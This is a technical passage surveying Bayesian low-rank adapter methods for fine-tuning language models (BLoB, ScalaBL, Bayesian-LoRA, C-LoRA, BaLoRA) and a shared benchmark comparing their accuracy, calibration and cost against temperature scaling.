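Suppose an adapter of rank 1 has two outputs, and B has the entries 2 and −1. If an entry of A has a standard deviation of 0.1, the two weights that depend on it have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, and one falls whenever the other rises. The weights in one column of W are therefore correlated, even though the entries of A vary independently. Each column holds the 4,096 weights attached to one input, and at rank 8 it can vary in only 8 directions.

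Each entry of A has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_p. This implies a Gaussian prior over the full weights W, centred on the pretrained W₀, with covariance σ_p²BBᵀ within each column. Wang and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the approximate posterior and the prior is the same over W as over A, so they can compute it with the smaller matrix A. But the prior over W depends on B, so it changes as fine-tuning fits B to the data, whereas Bayes' theorem assumes a prior fixed in advance.

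### How BLoB trains and predicts

Training minimises the negative of the evidence lower bound,

−E[log p(D | A, B)] + KL(q(A) ‖ p(A)),

and the penalty has an exact formula, apart from a constant:

KL = Σ (M² + Ω²) / (2σ_p²) − Σ log Ω.

The squared terms pull the means towards zero and limit the standard deviations. The logarithm keeps the standard deviations from collapsing to zero. Without any data, the penalty would be smallest at M = 0 and Ω = σ_p.

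The standard deviations start at around 0.002 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.2, so they may have to grow a hundredfold within 5,000 training steps. Blundell and colleagues computed each standard deviation as log(1 + e^ρ) and trained ρ, which makes this growth slow. BLoB instead sets the standard deviation Ω to G² and trains G. At a standard deviation of 0.01, the slope of the penalty is about −1 with respect to ρ and −20 with respect to G, and the same small change moves Ω about 20 times as far when made to G. One step with the same learning rate therefore changes the standard deviation about 400 times as much. When Wang and colleagues minimised the penalty alone, it took nearly 100,000 steps to converge with the old formula and about 5,000 with the new one.

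They also reversed the schedule that Blundell and colleagues recommended for dividing the penalty among batches. With four batches, the shares are 1/15, 2/15, 4/15 and 8/15, so the model first fits the data and the prior has more influence later. They stretched the schedule for small datasets and compressed it for large ones, because they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps.

A further difficulty is that all the examples in a batch normally share one sampled A. An unlucky sample then pushes all of them in the same direction. Drawing a separate matrix for each example would take more memory, so BLoB uses a technique called Flipout, which draws one noise matrix E per batch and flips signs at random for each example:

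z = W₀h + B( Mh + [(E ∘ Ω)(h ∘ s)] ∘ t ).

Here h is the layer's input, ∘ multiplies matching entries, and s and t are lists of random +1s and −1s. A noise entry of 0.3 may stay 0.3 for one example and become −0.3 for the next. Since Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, each example's weights still follow the right distribution, but the sign flips make the errors partly cancel across the batch.

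To make a prediction, BLoB samples ten adapters and averages their predicted probabilities. It can also run once with the mean M, which is as fast as ordinary LoRA but doesn't measure how much sampled adapters would disagree.

### What BLoB gained, and from what

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open language model with about 7 billion weights, on six datasets. Winogrande-small has 640 training examples, and Winogrande-medium has 2,560. ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA contain science questions, and BoolQ has 9,430 yes-or-no questions about passages. The baselines included ordinary LoRA with and without weight decay, Monte Carlo dropout, standard Bayes by Backprop on A, an ensemble of three adapters, and a Laplace approximation. The table gives accuracy, expected calibration error (ECE) and NLL on two of the datasets, averaged over three runs.

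| Method | Winogrande-small: accuracy | ECE | NLL | ARC-Easy: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 69.0% | 29.8% | 3.17 | 85.7% | 13.1% | 1.17 |
| Three adapters | 69.6% | 28.5% | 2.71 | 84.4% | 12.6% | 0.82 |
| Laplace | 69.2% | 4.2% | 0.60 | 80.1% | 33.3% | 0.88 |
| BLoB, mean only | 70.9% | 20.6% | 0.91 | 86.7% | 9.4% | 0.56 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 69.1% | 9.4% | 0.63 | 85.6% | 3.6% | 0.40 |

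The mean alone, without any averaging, gave most of the improvement in NLL. Much of the improvement therefore came from training with noise, which acted as regularisation. Averaging then lowered ECE and NLL further but reduced accuracy by one or two points.

The first comparison also made ordinary LoRA easy to beat. With four examples per batch, 5,000 steps is 31 passes through Winogrande-small, enough for severe overfitting. Wang and colleagues ran a second comparison with five passes and a higher learning rate. Ordinary LoRA's NLL on Winogrande-small was then 0.82, at almost the same accuracy, and BLoB's was 0.65, so stopping earlier removed most of the gap. On BoolQ, five passes take more than 5,000 steps, so training ran longer than before. Ordinary LoRA's NLL rose from 0.32 to 0.67, while BLoB's stayed at 0.31. A practical advantage of BLoB is that it depends much less on stopping at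 the right time.

A low NLL doesn't by itself mean that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Giving every BLoB answer on Winogrande-small a confidence of 69%, equal to its accuracy, would produce an NLL of 0.62, about the same as BLoB's 0.63. Using its ARC-Easy accuracy in the same way, with the remaining probability spread evenly over three other answers, gives about 0.57. BLoB's NLL of 0.40 on ARC-Easy is clearly better, so its confidence on that dataset must vary usefully from question to question.

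The Laplace result on ARC-Easy looks like a set-up failure. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for all datasets, and they acknowledge that the Laplace method failed to train properly on ARC-Challenge until they changed those settings. They didn't include temperature scaling.

"BLoB: Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation by Backpropagation for Large Language Models" also tested adapters trained on OpenBookQA on unfamiliar questions. On ARC-Easy, BLoB had the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL), 0.60. On college physics, its NLL was 1.46, worse than the ensemble's 1.39 and the Laplace approximation's 1.36. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 25% would also score 1.39, so BLoB was still overconfident on the physics questions, where its accuracy of 32% was little better than chance.

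Fine-tuning with BLoB took roughly 10 to 18% longer than with ordinary LoRA and used about 2 to 13% more memory. BLoB slowed prediction much more than it slowed fine-tuning. The Winogrande-small test took 17 seconds with one ordinary adapter, 193 with BLoB and 311 with the Laplace approximation, which also used three times as much memory as BLoB.

### ScalaBL and the size of the random part

ScalaBL is a variational method with far fewer random quantities. It places a vector s of r numbers between the two adapter matrices,

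W = W₀ + B diag(s) A,

and learns a Gaussian over s. The matrices A and B have ordinary single values. At rank 8, the layer needs a mean and a variance for 8 numbers, 16 in all, compared with BLoB's 32,768 standard deviations. If Llama-2-7B has adapters on 65 matrices, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, the totals are 1,040 and about 2.1 million.

Each number in s scales one direction of the correction. For an input x, the correction is the sum of sₖ(aₖ·x)bₖ, where aₖ is row k of A and bₖ is column k of B. If aₖ·x is zero, varying sₖ changes nothing, and if this holds for all eight rows, every sampled network gives the same output. BLoB varies each entry of A separately, so its sampled networks can still give different outputs for such an input. It can therefore represent uncertainty about the weights for input directions that the fine-tuning data never covered, while ScalaBL can only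 make the learned correction stronger or weaker. Whether real prompts require BLoB's larger distribution is an empirical question, and the extra memory is small compared with a model of 7 billion weights.

### Bayesian-LoRA: a small matrix that controls both adapters

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) borrows from sparse Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and the computation needed for exact prediction grows with the cube of the number of training examples. A sparse version summarises the data with a small set of inducing variables and infers the rest of the function from them.

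In Bayesian-LoRA the inducing variables form a 9 × 9 matrix U. Learned matrices on either side expand it:

M(U) = T_r U T_c.

The product has the same general form as BA, with a small random core in the middle. Lin and colleagues call this a structural isomorphism, though they stress that the two are not algebraically equivalent. During training, they sample U, use it to generate both A and B with a little extra noise in each, and multiply the two to get the adapter. A normalising flow, which is an invertible function with learned parameters, transforms the Gaussian over U so that the posterior can be non-Gaussian.

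Lin and colleagues checked that the method includes ordinary LoRA as a limiting case. With almost no spread in U and no flow, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 77.8%, against 77.7% for ordinary LoRA, and ECE and NLL also matched. The full method reached 81.6%, and removing the flow lowered this to 79.0%, with almost the same ECE.

In their abstract, they claim up to 84% lower ECE for about 1.2 times the training cost. The 84% refers to Llama-2-7B on Winogrande-small, where ECE fell from 30.8% with ordinary LoRA to 4.9%. The relative reduction was larger on Winogrande-medium, where ECE fell by 88%, from 24.9% to 3.0%. Both comparisons are with ordinary LoRA, which has the worst ECE of the baselines on these datasets, so the reductions are smaller against the other baselines.

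| ECE | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 30.8% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 9.4% | 4.9% |
| Winogrande-medium | 24.9% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1% | 4.6% | 7.5% | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8% | 7.2% | 3.5% | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| BoolQ | 7.4% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

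On Winogrande-small, the reduction is 62% relative to temperature scaling and 37% relative to the Laplace approximation. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling has half the ECE of Bayesian-LoRA. The BLoB figures in this comparison are identical to those in Wang and colleagues' paper. However, Wang and colleagues put adapters on the query and value matrices of the attention layers, while Lin and colleagues put them on the query and key matrices, so small differences between the columns mean little.

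Bayesian-LoRA had the highest accuracy on five of the six datasets and the lowest NLL on all but the two Winogrande sets. On the small Winogrande set, its NLL was 0.79, worse than temperature scaling's 0.68 and the 0.69 from giving both answers 50%. The headline ECE of 4.9% comes from the same dataset. These two results are compatible only if some mistakes carry very high confidence or if errors cancel within the bins.

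As stated, training on Winogrande-medium requires 1.229 times the resources of ordinary LoRA and adds 0.42 million parameters. But the results above use four samples per prediction, which takes 2.79 times as long as one ordinary pass, while two samples take 1.52 times as long.

Much of the gain may not come from a distribution over weights. On ARC, going from one sample to ten left the NLL at 0.425 and lowered ECE only from 6.04% to 5.99%. If the sampled adapters disagreed usefully, averaging more of them should have changed the predictions. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence without any posterior by replacing the target probabilities of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones. With two answers and their setting of 0.1, the usual formula would give targets of 0.95 and 0.05. A search over learning rates and weight decay also changed calibration, lowering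 ECE on Winogrande-small to 2.7% but raising it on Winogrande-medium to 7.9%, while accuracy rose by about two points on both.

The abstract's other figure, a 76% reduction in NLL, matches an experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion weights, on the MATH dataset of mathematics problems. NLL over the worked solutions fell from 2.165 to 0.513, and ECE fell from 12.2% to 5.8%. The Laplace approximation reached an NLL of 0.81, and BLoB reached 1.21. On Qwen3-30B, which has 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion for each token, NLL fell from 1.096 to 0.721 and accuracy hardly changed. These results are harder to dismiss as a correction for overfitting on a few hundred examples, because training made only one pass through the data, at least with the larger model.

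A larger U improved calibration, with little further benefit beyond 16 × 16, but going from 9 to 16 raised the number of trainable weights from 4.9 to 7.0 million. Rank-based variants such as BaRA and DALorRA focus on the choice of rank. Engineers normally fix an adapter's rank in advance, and the posterior is then calculated as if that rank were correct. The vector s in ScalaBL's formula shows how a distribution could represent uncertainty about the rank, and so about how complex the correction should be. Suppose the prior favours values near zero. If the data don't shift one of the eight numbers in s away from zero, that direction drops out and the adapter behaves as if it had rank 7. If the data are inconclusive, some sampled adapters use the direction and others barely do.

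### Ensembles of adapters

The members of a deep ensemble can also be adapters on the same frozen model. Adapters are small, so storing several takes little space, but each still needs its own training run and its own forward pass for each prediction.

In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the ensemble of three barely improved on ordinary LoRA, and on BoolQ its ECE was three times as high. This may be partly because they averaged the members' scores before the softmax, whereas BLoB averages probabilities. Averaging scores can hide most of the disagreement between members. Suppose one adapter favours "yes" by 8 points and another favours "no" by 2. Averaging the scores leaves "yes" ahead by 3, a probability of 0.95, while averaging the probabilities, 0.9997 and 0.12, gives 0.56.

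The results on OpenBookQA are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues appear to have swapped the results for the ensemble and LoRA plus weight decay between two tables. The ensemble has an ECE of 15.3% and an NLL of 1.06 in one table, but 13.3% and 0.75 in the other.

With five passes through the data, the ensemble improved ECE and NLL on all six datasets. On Winogrande-medium, the ensemble's NLL was 0.56, compared with 0.88 for a single adapter and 0.54 for BLoB. Overfitted adapters probably make poor ensemble members because they are all extremely confident. They may also often be confident in the same wrong answer, because they share the frozen weights and the training data.

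Lin and colleagues tested a version that needs less compute because it saves three copies of the adapter during a single run. On Winogrande-small, it lowered NLL from 2.75 to 1.31 and ECE from 30.8% to 25.2%. It needs no extra training, but temperature scaling did far better on both measures with a single pass.

### Uncertainty that depends on the input

With BLoB, the distribution over adapters is the same for every question. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025), in *C-LoRA*, let it change with the input. They insert a small square matrix into the adapter,

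ΔW = B Eₓ A,

and a small neural network in each layer chooses the mean and standard deviation of every entry of Eₓ. This network doesn't have to read the text itself. It receives Ax, the short list of numbers that A has already extracted from the layer's input. At rank 8 it takes in 8 numbers, has 64 hidden units and returns 128 numbers, a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 64 entries. That requires about 8,900 weights per layer, more than ScalaBL needs and fewer than BLoB.

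Rahmati and colleagues compared C-LoRA with BLoB, the Laplace approximation, an ensemble, dropout and LoRA with weight decay, using Llama-2-7B and the same six datasets as the BLoB tests. They report that C-LoRA consistently generalised better and estimated uncertainty better than the other uncertainty-aware methods. C-LoRA trained for 1,500 steps on most datasets and the baselines for 5,000. This difference could have favoured C-LoRA, because long training did a lot of harm to ordinary LoRA in Wang and colleagues' tests. However, Rahmati and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data and used it to choose when to stop.

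BaLoRA instead returns to random entries in A. Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, give each entry a standard deviation proportional to its own size:

A_kj ~ N(θ_kj, α(x) θ_kj²).

A small network computes α from the input, and the variance of each weight in A is α times the weight squared. With α = 0.1, a weight of 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.063, and a weight of 0.02 has a standard deviation of 0.0063. BaLoRA computes the mean and variance of each entry of Ax and samples those entries instead of the whole matrix, which takes 8 random numbers at rank 8. If a row of A is (0.2, −0.1), the input is (3, 1) and α is 0.1, that row's entry of Ax has mean 0.5 and variance 0.1 × (0.2² × 3² + 0.1² × 1²) = 0.037.

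The prior is also unusual. It is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance θ² × p/(1 − p), where p acts as a dropout probability. Because the prior's width scales with the learned weight θ, the divergence from the prior depends on α and p but not on θ. The prior therefore doesn't favor small corrections over large ones, and only pulls α towards p/(1 − p), which is about 0.11 when p is 0.1.

Coscia and colleagues emphasise accuracy. On eight commonsense tasks, BaLoRA beat LoRA on seven with Llama-2-7B and on all eight with Llama-3-8B. The largest gain was on ARC-Challenge with Llama-3-8B, from 71.2% to 78.6%. They describe the comparison as controlled, with identical settings, but their LoRA figures exactly match those they elsewhere attribute to an earlier paper, so the two methods may not have been trained side by side. Against HiRA, a LoRA variant that doesn't estimate uncertainty, BaLoRA usually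 led by about one percentage point, but HiRA won on both ARC sets.

The main results for these language tasks include accuracy but not ECE or NLL. Coscia and colleagues measured calibration on four image datasets, where BaLoRA and LoRA differed very little. ECE on CIFAR-100 was 4.12% with BaLoRA and 4.25% with LoRA, and on a dataset of flowers it was 0.63% with BaLoRA and 0.62% with LoRA. These results don't show that BaLoRA makes language-model answers better calibrated.

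Coscia and colleagues' most relevant test for detecting errors comes from chemistry. They fine-tuned a model to predict the band gap of porous crystals called metal-organic frameworks, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, and compared each prediction's uncertainty with its actual error. The rank correlation, which is 1 if the two produce the same ordering and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.346 for BaLoRA and 0.309 for an ensemble of LoRA adapters. BaLoRA needed only one training run, and drawing more samples improved how well its uncertainty ranked the errors. But Coscia and colleagues call the correlation moderate, and it still leaves many large errors with low uncertainty.

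Training on images with BaLoRA took 1.29 times the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, while ordinary LoRA took 1.003 times. BaLoRA also used about a fifth more memory than LoRA. At prediction time, an engineer can fold the mean adapter into the model with no overhead, but this gives up the sampled uncertainty.

### Whether the noise shrinks as data accumulate

Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the model is trained on more relevant examples, but input-dependent noise need not, as the training objectives of BLoB and C-LoRA show. In BLoB, the whole dataset shares one distribution over A, with one penalty in the objective. With ten times the data, there are ten times as many likelihood terms but still one penalty, so the data increasingly determine the result. C-LoRA has a separate Eₓ and a separate penalty for each example, so the number of penalties grows in proportion to the data and the balance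 between fit and prior stays the same.

A model with one number shows the difference. Let the prior on the number have variance 1, and let each observation equal the number plus noise of variance 1. If all N observations share the same number, its posterior variance is 1/(1 + N), which is 0.09 after 10 observations and 0.001 after 1,000. If each observation has its own number, the best Gaussian for it has variance 1/2, however many other observations there are. In real adapters, training can also change A and B so that the adapter's noise has less effect on the answer, but nothing in C-LoRA's objective forces this to happen.

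Rahmati and colleagues acknowledge that C-LoRA models only aleatoric uncertainty. That makes sense for questions on which competent people disagree. The benefit of the noise on a multiple-choice test is less clear, since the softmax can already spread probability over several answers.

BaLoRA is harder to classify. Coscia and colleagues treat its noise as uncertainty about the weights and write the distribution over A as a posterior. But a posterior p(θ | D) depends on the training data, not on later inputs, because in an ordinary classifier a new input without its label carries no information about the weights. When α depends on x, the model uses a different distribution over A for each input. Coscia and colleagues also write their objective for a single input, with the penalty inside it. If training applies that penalty to every example, adding data won't reduce the penalty's relative influence,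 and there is no general reason to expect α to shrink.

This kind of noise may still help to find errors, as the band-gap result suggests, because a network can learn which sorts of input tend to be difficult. But on inputs unlike any in the fine-tuning set, the small network that sets the noise is extrapolating from one set of weights, and it can be wrong in the same way as the model it is meant to check. As a possible remedy, Rahmati and colleagues mention putting a distribution over the weights of that small network, or over A or B, in addition to the input-dependent noise. An engineer could test any of these methods by fine-tuning on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples of the same task and measuring how much the sampled adapters disagree on a fixed set of questions.

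## Tests of Bayesian adapters on a common benchmark

The inventors of an adapter method usually choose the model, baselines and training schedule they test it with, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Bayesian Adaptation Gym, a benchmark that Samplawski and colleagues presented at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in August 2026, runs nine methods under shared settings. The benchmark is not fully independent, because four of its five authors also wrote *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), which introduced ScalaBL, one of the nine methods.

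### Shared settings

Samplawski and colleagues tested five Qwen3 text models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with 2, 4 and 8 billion. Every adapter has rank 8, and training normally takes 5,000 steps with four examples per step. Methods that use sampling take the average of ten predictions, and each result is the mean over four random seeds. The other settings were copied from each method's original code. This treats the methods alike, but settings that worked for an older model may not suit Qwen3.

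Three of the nine methods use a single adapter: ordinary LoRA, LoRA with weight decay, and ordinary LoRA followed by temperature scaling. The others are Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten adapters, the Laplace approximation, BLoB, ScalaBL and training-free Bayesianization (TFB). TFB adds noise to a trained adapter and searches for the most noise it can add while barely changing the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on the training data.

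Besides accuracy, NLL and expected calibration error (ECE), the benchmark reports the Brier score. For each question, take the difference between each answer's predicted probability and its true value (1 for the correct answer, 0 for the others), square it, and add up the squares. The Brier score is the average of these sums over all questions. On a two-answer question, a model that gives the correct answer 80% scores 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and one that gives each answer 50% scores 0.5. The worst possible score is 2, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average as they do with NLL.

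### Questions the model could already answer

Most earlier tests of Bayesian adapters used multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. Samplawski and colleagues object that current models already answer most of these questions correctly, so fine-tuning can improve them little. They call the possible improvement headroom, and the table shows it for their models with 8 billion weights. The last column gives the number of passes through the dataset in 5,000 training steps of four examples each, or 20,000 examples in total.

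| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | NLL before and after | Training examples | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 91.2% → 91.8% | 0.947 → 0.833 | 1,119 | 18 |
| Winogrande-small | 51.1% → 76.0% | 1.656 → 2.614 | 640 | 31 |
| Circuit Logic | 38.7% → 84.2% | 2.007 → 0.294 | 10,000 | 2 |
| SLAKE | 78.9% → 89.2% | 0.778 → 0.980 | 1,681 | 12 |
| SymbolicRegressionQA | 67.3% → 96.6% | 1.918 → 0.092 | 10,000 | 2 |
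| MathVerse | 50.2% → 51.3% | 1.749 → 4.757 | 1,465 | 14 |

Fine-tuning barely improved accuracy on ARC-Challenge. The benchmark's appendix gives the accuracy after fine-tuning as 91.2%, which would mean no gain at all. When fine-tuning improves a model so little, a Bayesian adapter mainly recalibrates the model's existing answers, and temperature scaling can do that with far less computation.

Fine-tuning on Winogrande-small led to the familiar overconfidence, with higher accuracy but a worse NLL. The same happened on SLAKE, a set of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, and on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. On MathVerse, accuracy hardly changed, while the NLL nearly tripled from a value already worse than that of assigning equal probability to every answer. Both measures improved on the two large datasets, where training made only two passes through the data.

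### Calibration on familiar questions

OpenBookQA is one of the older tests with little room for improvement. With the 8-billion-weight model, temperature scaling lowered the NLL of ordinary LoRA from 0.350 to 0.221 and its ECE from 5.6% to 3.3%. BLoB reached 0.217 and 3.3%, and ScalaBL reached 0.210 and 2.6%. BLoB's NLL was 0.041 lower than temperature scaling's at the smallest model size, but the two differed by at most 0.004 at the four larger sizes. The methods also differ little in accuracy. The test has only 500 questions, so an accuracy of 92% has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than any difference in accuracy between the methods at 8 billion weights.

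More room for improvement didn't by itself favour the Bayesian methods. On Circuit Logic, where the model predicts the output of a diagram of logic gates, ordinary LoRA had an NLL of 0.294, better than BLoB's 0.311, ScalaBL's 0.356 and TFB's 0.373. On SymbolicRegressionQA, where the model picks which of four formulas produced a plotted curve, ordinary LoRA scored 0.092, BLoB 0.102 and ScalaBL 0.141. Ten thousand training examples probably determine the adapter well enough that averaging over plausible alternatives helps little.

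The Bayesian methods helped more on smaller datasets. On SLAKE, NLL fell from 0.980 with ordinary LoRA to 0.276 with BLoB and 0.265 with ScalaBL, though temperature scaling also reached 0.270. ScalaBL did best on MathVerse, with an accuracy of 58.4% against 51.3% for ordinary LoRA, and an NLL of 1.072 against 1.136 for temperature scaling. The test has only 315 questions, but ScalaBL was also more accurate than ordinary LoRA with both smaller vision-language models. These results fit Samplawski and colleagues' view that Bayesian adapters help most when the base model knows little about the task and labelled examples are few.

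A good ECE can be misleading, as it was with the smallest model. On Winogrande-small, BLoB had an ECE of 1.6% and ordinary LoRA 40.1%. But each question has two possible answers, and BLoB's accuracy was only 50.1%, compared with 57.4% for ordinary LoRA. BLoB's NLL of 0.694 is about what it would get by giving each answer a probability of 50%. It had learned nothing useful from the training data and was well calibrated only because its confidence was as low as its accuracy. ScalaBL had a similar problem with the 1.7-billion-weight model, where its accuracy was 51.0% and ordinary LoRA's was 59.7%.

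The Laplace approximation failed in another way, by making the largest model underconfident. On ARC-Challenge, its ECE was 5.7% with the smallest model and 45.7% with the largest. The largest model answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence must have been only about 44%. The cause may be the settings more than the method, because the benchmark found an ECE of 35.1% for Laplace on ARC-Easy with the 8-billion-weight model, while Lin and colleagues reported 3.4% with Llama-2-7B.

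### More training data

Winogrande comes in several nested training sets with one shared test set, which makes it possible to vary the amount of data and keep the task the same. These are the NLLs for Qwen3-8B:

| Training examples | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 3.030 | 0.636 | 2.540 | 0.652 | 0.722 | 0.803 |
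| 640 | 2.614 | 0.583 | 1.803 | 0.605 | 0.613 | 0.648 |
| 2,558 | 1.415 | 0.516 | 0.738 | 0.466 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| 10,234 | 0.362 | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.338 | 0.356 | 0.390 |

The Bayesian methods do much better than ordinary LoRA with little training data, but hardly better with 10,234 examples. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when the training set is small. However, every run takes 5,000 steps, so the model goes through the smallest set 125 times and the largest only twice. Part of the Bayesian advantage may again be protection against training for too long, and none of the nine methods tested is an adapter with early stopping.

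Temperature scaling had the best NLL with 160 and 640 examples, but the three Bayesian methods in the table overtook it at 2,558. BLoB still did better on the smaller sets by other measures. With 640 examples, its accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 76.0% for temperature scaling, and its Brier score was 0.341, compared with 0.366. Training with noise sometimes improves accuracy, which temperature scaling can't do.

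With 10,234 training examples, temperature scaling made the NLL slightly worse than the unscaled adapter's. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so a temperature fitted on plenty of well-matched data should do no noticeable harm. The validation questions came from the part of the largest Winogrande training set that the smaller sets don't use, and they may be easier than the test questions. If so, temperature scaling can work somewhat better here than the benchmark results suggest.

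### The price of validation data

Defenders of Bayesian adapters can reply that temperature scaling needs labelled examples that the adapter hasn't trained on. The benchmark's Winogrande validation set has 30,164 examples, 47 times as many as the small training set. Anyone with that many labels would train on most of them. BLoB and ScalaBL can train on every labelled example and still learn how uncertain their predictions should be.

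The reply holds for Winogrande, but fitting a single temperature doesn't take thousands of examples. On ARC-Challenge, which has 299 validation questions, temperature scaling lowered ECE from 7.9% to 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for BLoB. Holding back some of the training data to fit the temperature would also lower accuracy only slightly. Going from 160 to 640 Winogrande examples raised ordinary LoRA's accuracy by 4.3 points. If accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of examples, giving up a fifth of the 640 would lower it by about 0.7 points. The temperature would then be fitted on only 128 examples, so it would be less precise.

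Bayesian methods may also need held-out data, to choose the width of the prior or, as with C-LoRA, to decide when to stop training. The reply is strongest when someone has a few dozen labels and a Bayesian method whose default settings work. Someone with more data could also combine the two by fitting a temperature to a Bayesian adapter's averaged predictions. The benchmark applies temperature scaling only to ordinary LoRA.

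### Questions from other subjects

A temperature fitted on familiar questions might not suit unfamiliar ones, and Bayesian averaging ought to have an advantage there. Samplawski and colleagues tested this by training on OpenBookQA and asking questions on five subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The NLLs for Qwen3-8B were:

| Test questions | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace | BLoB | ScalaBL |
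|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (familiar) | 0.350 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.217 | 0.210 |
| Biology | 0.558 | 0.387 | 0.412 | 0.336 | 0.304 |
| Computer science | 1.230 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.949 | 0.861 |
| Chemistry | 1.063 | 0.710 | 0.784 | 0.852 | 0.734 |
| Mathematics | 1.638 | 1.028 | 1.042 | 1.115 | 1.053 |
| Physics | 1.692 | 0.965 | 0.992 | 1.215 | 1.039 |

Temperature scaling had the best NLL on every subject except biology. Its calibration worsened when the subject changed, with ECE rising from 3.3% on OpenBookQA to 16.9% on physics, but BLoB's ECE rose from 3.3% to 22.3% and ScalaBL's from 2.6% to 21.9%. Ordinary LoRA was overconfident on both the old and the new questions, so a temperature that lowered its confidence helped on both, although the reduction was too small for physics. With the smallest model, BLoB had a modestly better NLL than temperature scaling on four of the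 five subjects.

These questions have the headroom problem too, since most of the model's knowledge of physics comes from pretraining and is stored in the frozen weights, which the posterior over the adapter doesn't cover. The benchmark also includes a cleaner test, in which the same logic problem can be written as a circuit diagram or a formula, and the model is trained on one form and tested on the other.

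The results depend heavily on model size. With 8 billion weights, BLoB trained on formulas answered 74.0% of the diagram questions correctly, against 64.5% for ordinary LoRA. When trained on diagrams and tested on formulas, the two were nearly equal, at 83.0% and 82.3%. On that same test, BLoB did better than ordinary LoRA with 4 billion weights (80.3% against 66.0%) but worse with 1.7 billion (66.4% against 78.4%). With four seeds and such large differences in both directions, these results are a poor basis for predicting how BLoB will handle other changes of format.

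In one of these tests, temperature scaling failed as its critics would expect. It raised the 4-billion-weight model's NLL from 0.773 to 0.848 when the model was trained on formulas and tested on diagrams. The temperature that suited the formulas apparently made the model more confident, which was the wrong correction for the diagrams. BLoB had an NLL of 0.676, barely better than a coin toss, and its results varied widely between seeds. Ordinary LoRA got exactly 61.3% of the diagrams right with all four seeds, which suggests that it gave the same answer to every question.

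### Noisy medical images

For SLAKE, Samplawski and colleagues added noise to the radiology images at test time. They doubled the noise's standard deviation in steps from 1 to 128, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They evaluated each of the four trained adapters ten times at each noise level because the noise is random.

Every method became less accurate and had a worse NLL as the noise increased. At the highest noise level, ordinary LoRA still gave wrong answers with high confidence (low entropy). BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and the Laplace approximation all had much higher entropy on the questions they got wrong. So did temperature scaling, which again came close to the Bayesian methods.

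Temperature scaling produced similar entropy on the mistakes, although it uses no information about which weights the data left undetermined. The high entropy of the Bayesian methods may therefore reflect lower confidence in general, with little disagreement among the sampled adapters. The mutual information between the answer and the weights would measure that disagreement separately. The experiment also averages entropy only over wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether entropy was lower on right answers.

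### Choosing which examples to label

Active learning, in which the model's uncertainty decides which examples to label next, gives Bayesian adapters their best result in the benchmark. The experiment used SymbolicRegressionQA and the 8-billion-weight vision-language model, and started from ten random labelled questions. Each round had four steps:

1. Train a new adapter from scratch for 1,000 steps on the questions labelled so far.
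2. Draw 1,000 unlabelled questions at random and score the model's uncertainty on each.
3. Obtain labels for the ten with the highest scores.
4. Add them to the training set and start the next round.

The score was the entropy of the prediction for methods with a single adapter, and the mutual information between the answer and the weights for methods that sample adapters. The second criterion is called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). Among questions with equal entropy, BALD gives higher scores to those on which the sampled adapters disagree, because a label would show which adapters are right.

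All the Bayesian methods except Laplace had a better NLL than the single-adapter methods. ScalaBL did especially well, followed by deep ensembles and TFB. BLoB, often among the best in the calibration tests, did about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the Laplace approximation did badly because a handful of examples is too few to estimate the curvature well.

Each method both chose the examples and trained on them, so we can't tell whether a better result came from the choice of examples or from the training. ScalaBL might have had a better NLL on any 50 examples because, as its inventors suggest, its small random part regularises the adapter. One could test this by training ordinary LoRA on examples chosen by ScalaBL, or by training ScalaBL on randomly chosen examples.

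Even so, temperature scaling is awkward to use in this setting. Someone who labels ten questions at a time because labels are expensive is unlikely to have hundreds more labelled questions set aside to fit a temperature.

### Memory and time

The benchmark measures memory and prediction time on Winogrande with all five text models. Nearly all the methods need the same peak memory as a single adapter, because they run the sampled adapters one after another. The exception is the Laplace approximation, which needs far more memory, and the gap widens as the model grows.

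The methods with a single adapter need one pass through the model for each prediction. The methods that sample need ten, and none of them is significantly faster than the others. The Laplace approximation doesn't sample networks, but it is slower than ordinary LoRA because it needs the derivatives of the answer scores with respect to the adapter's weights for every new input, which requires backpropagation through the model.

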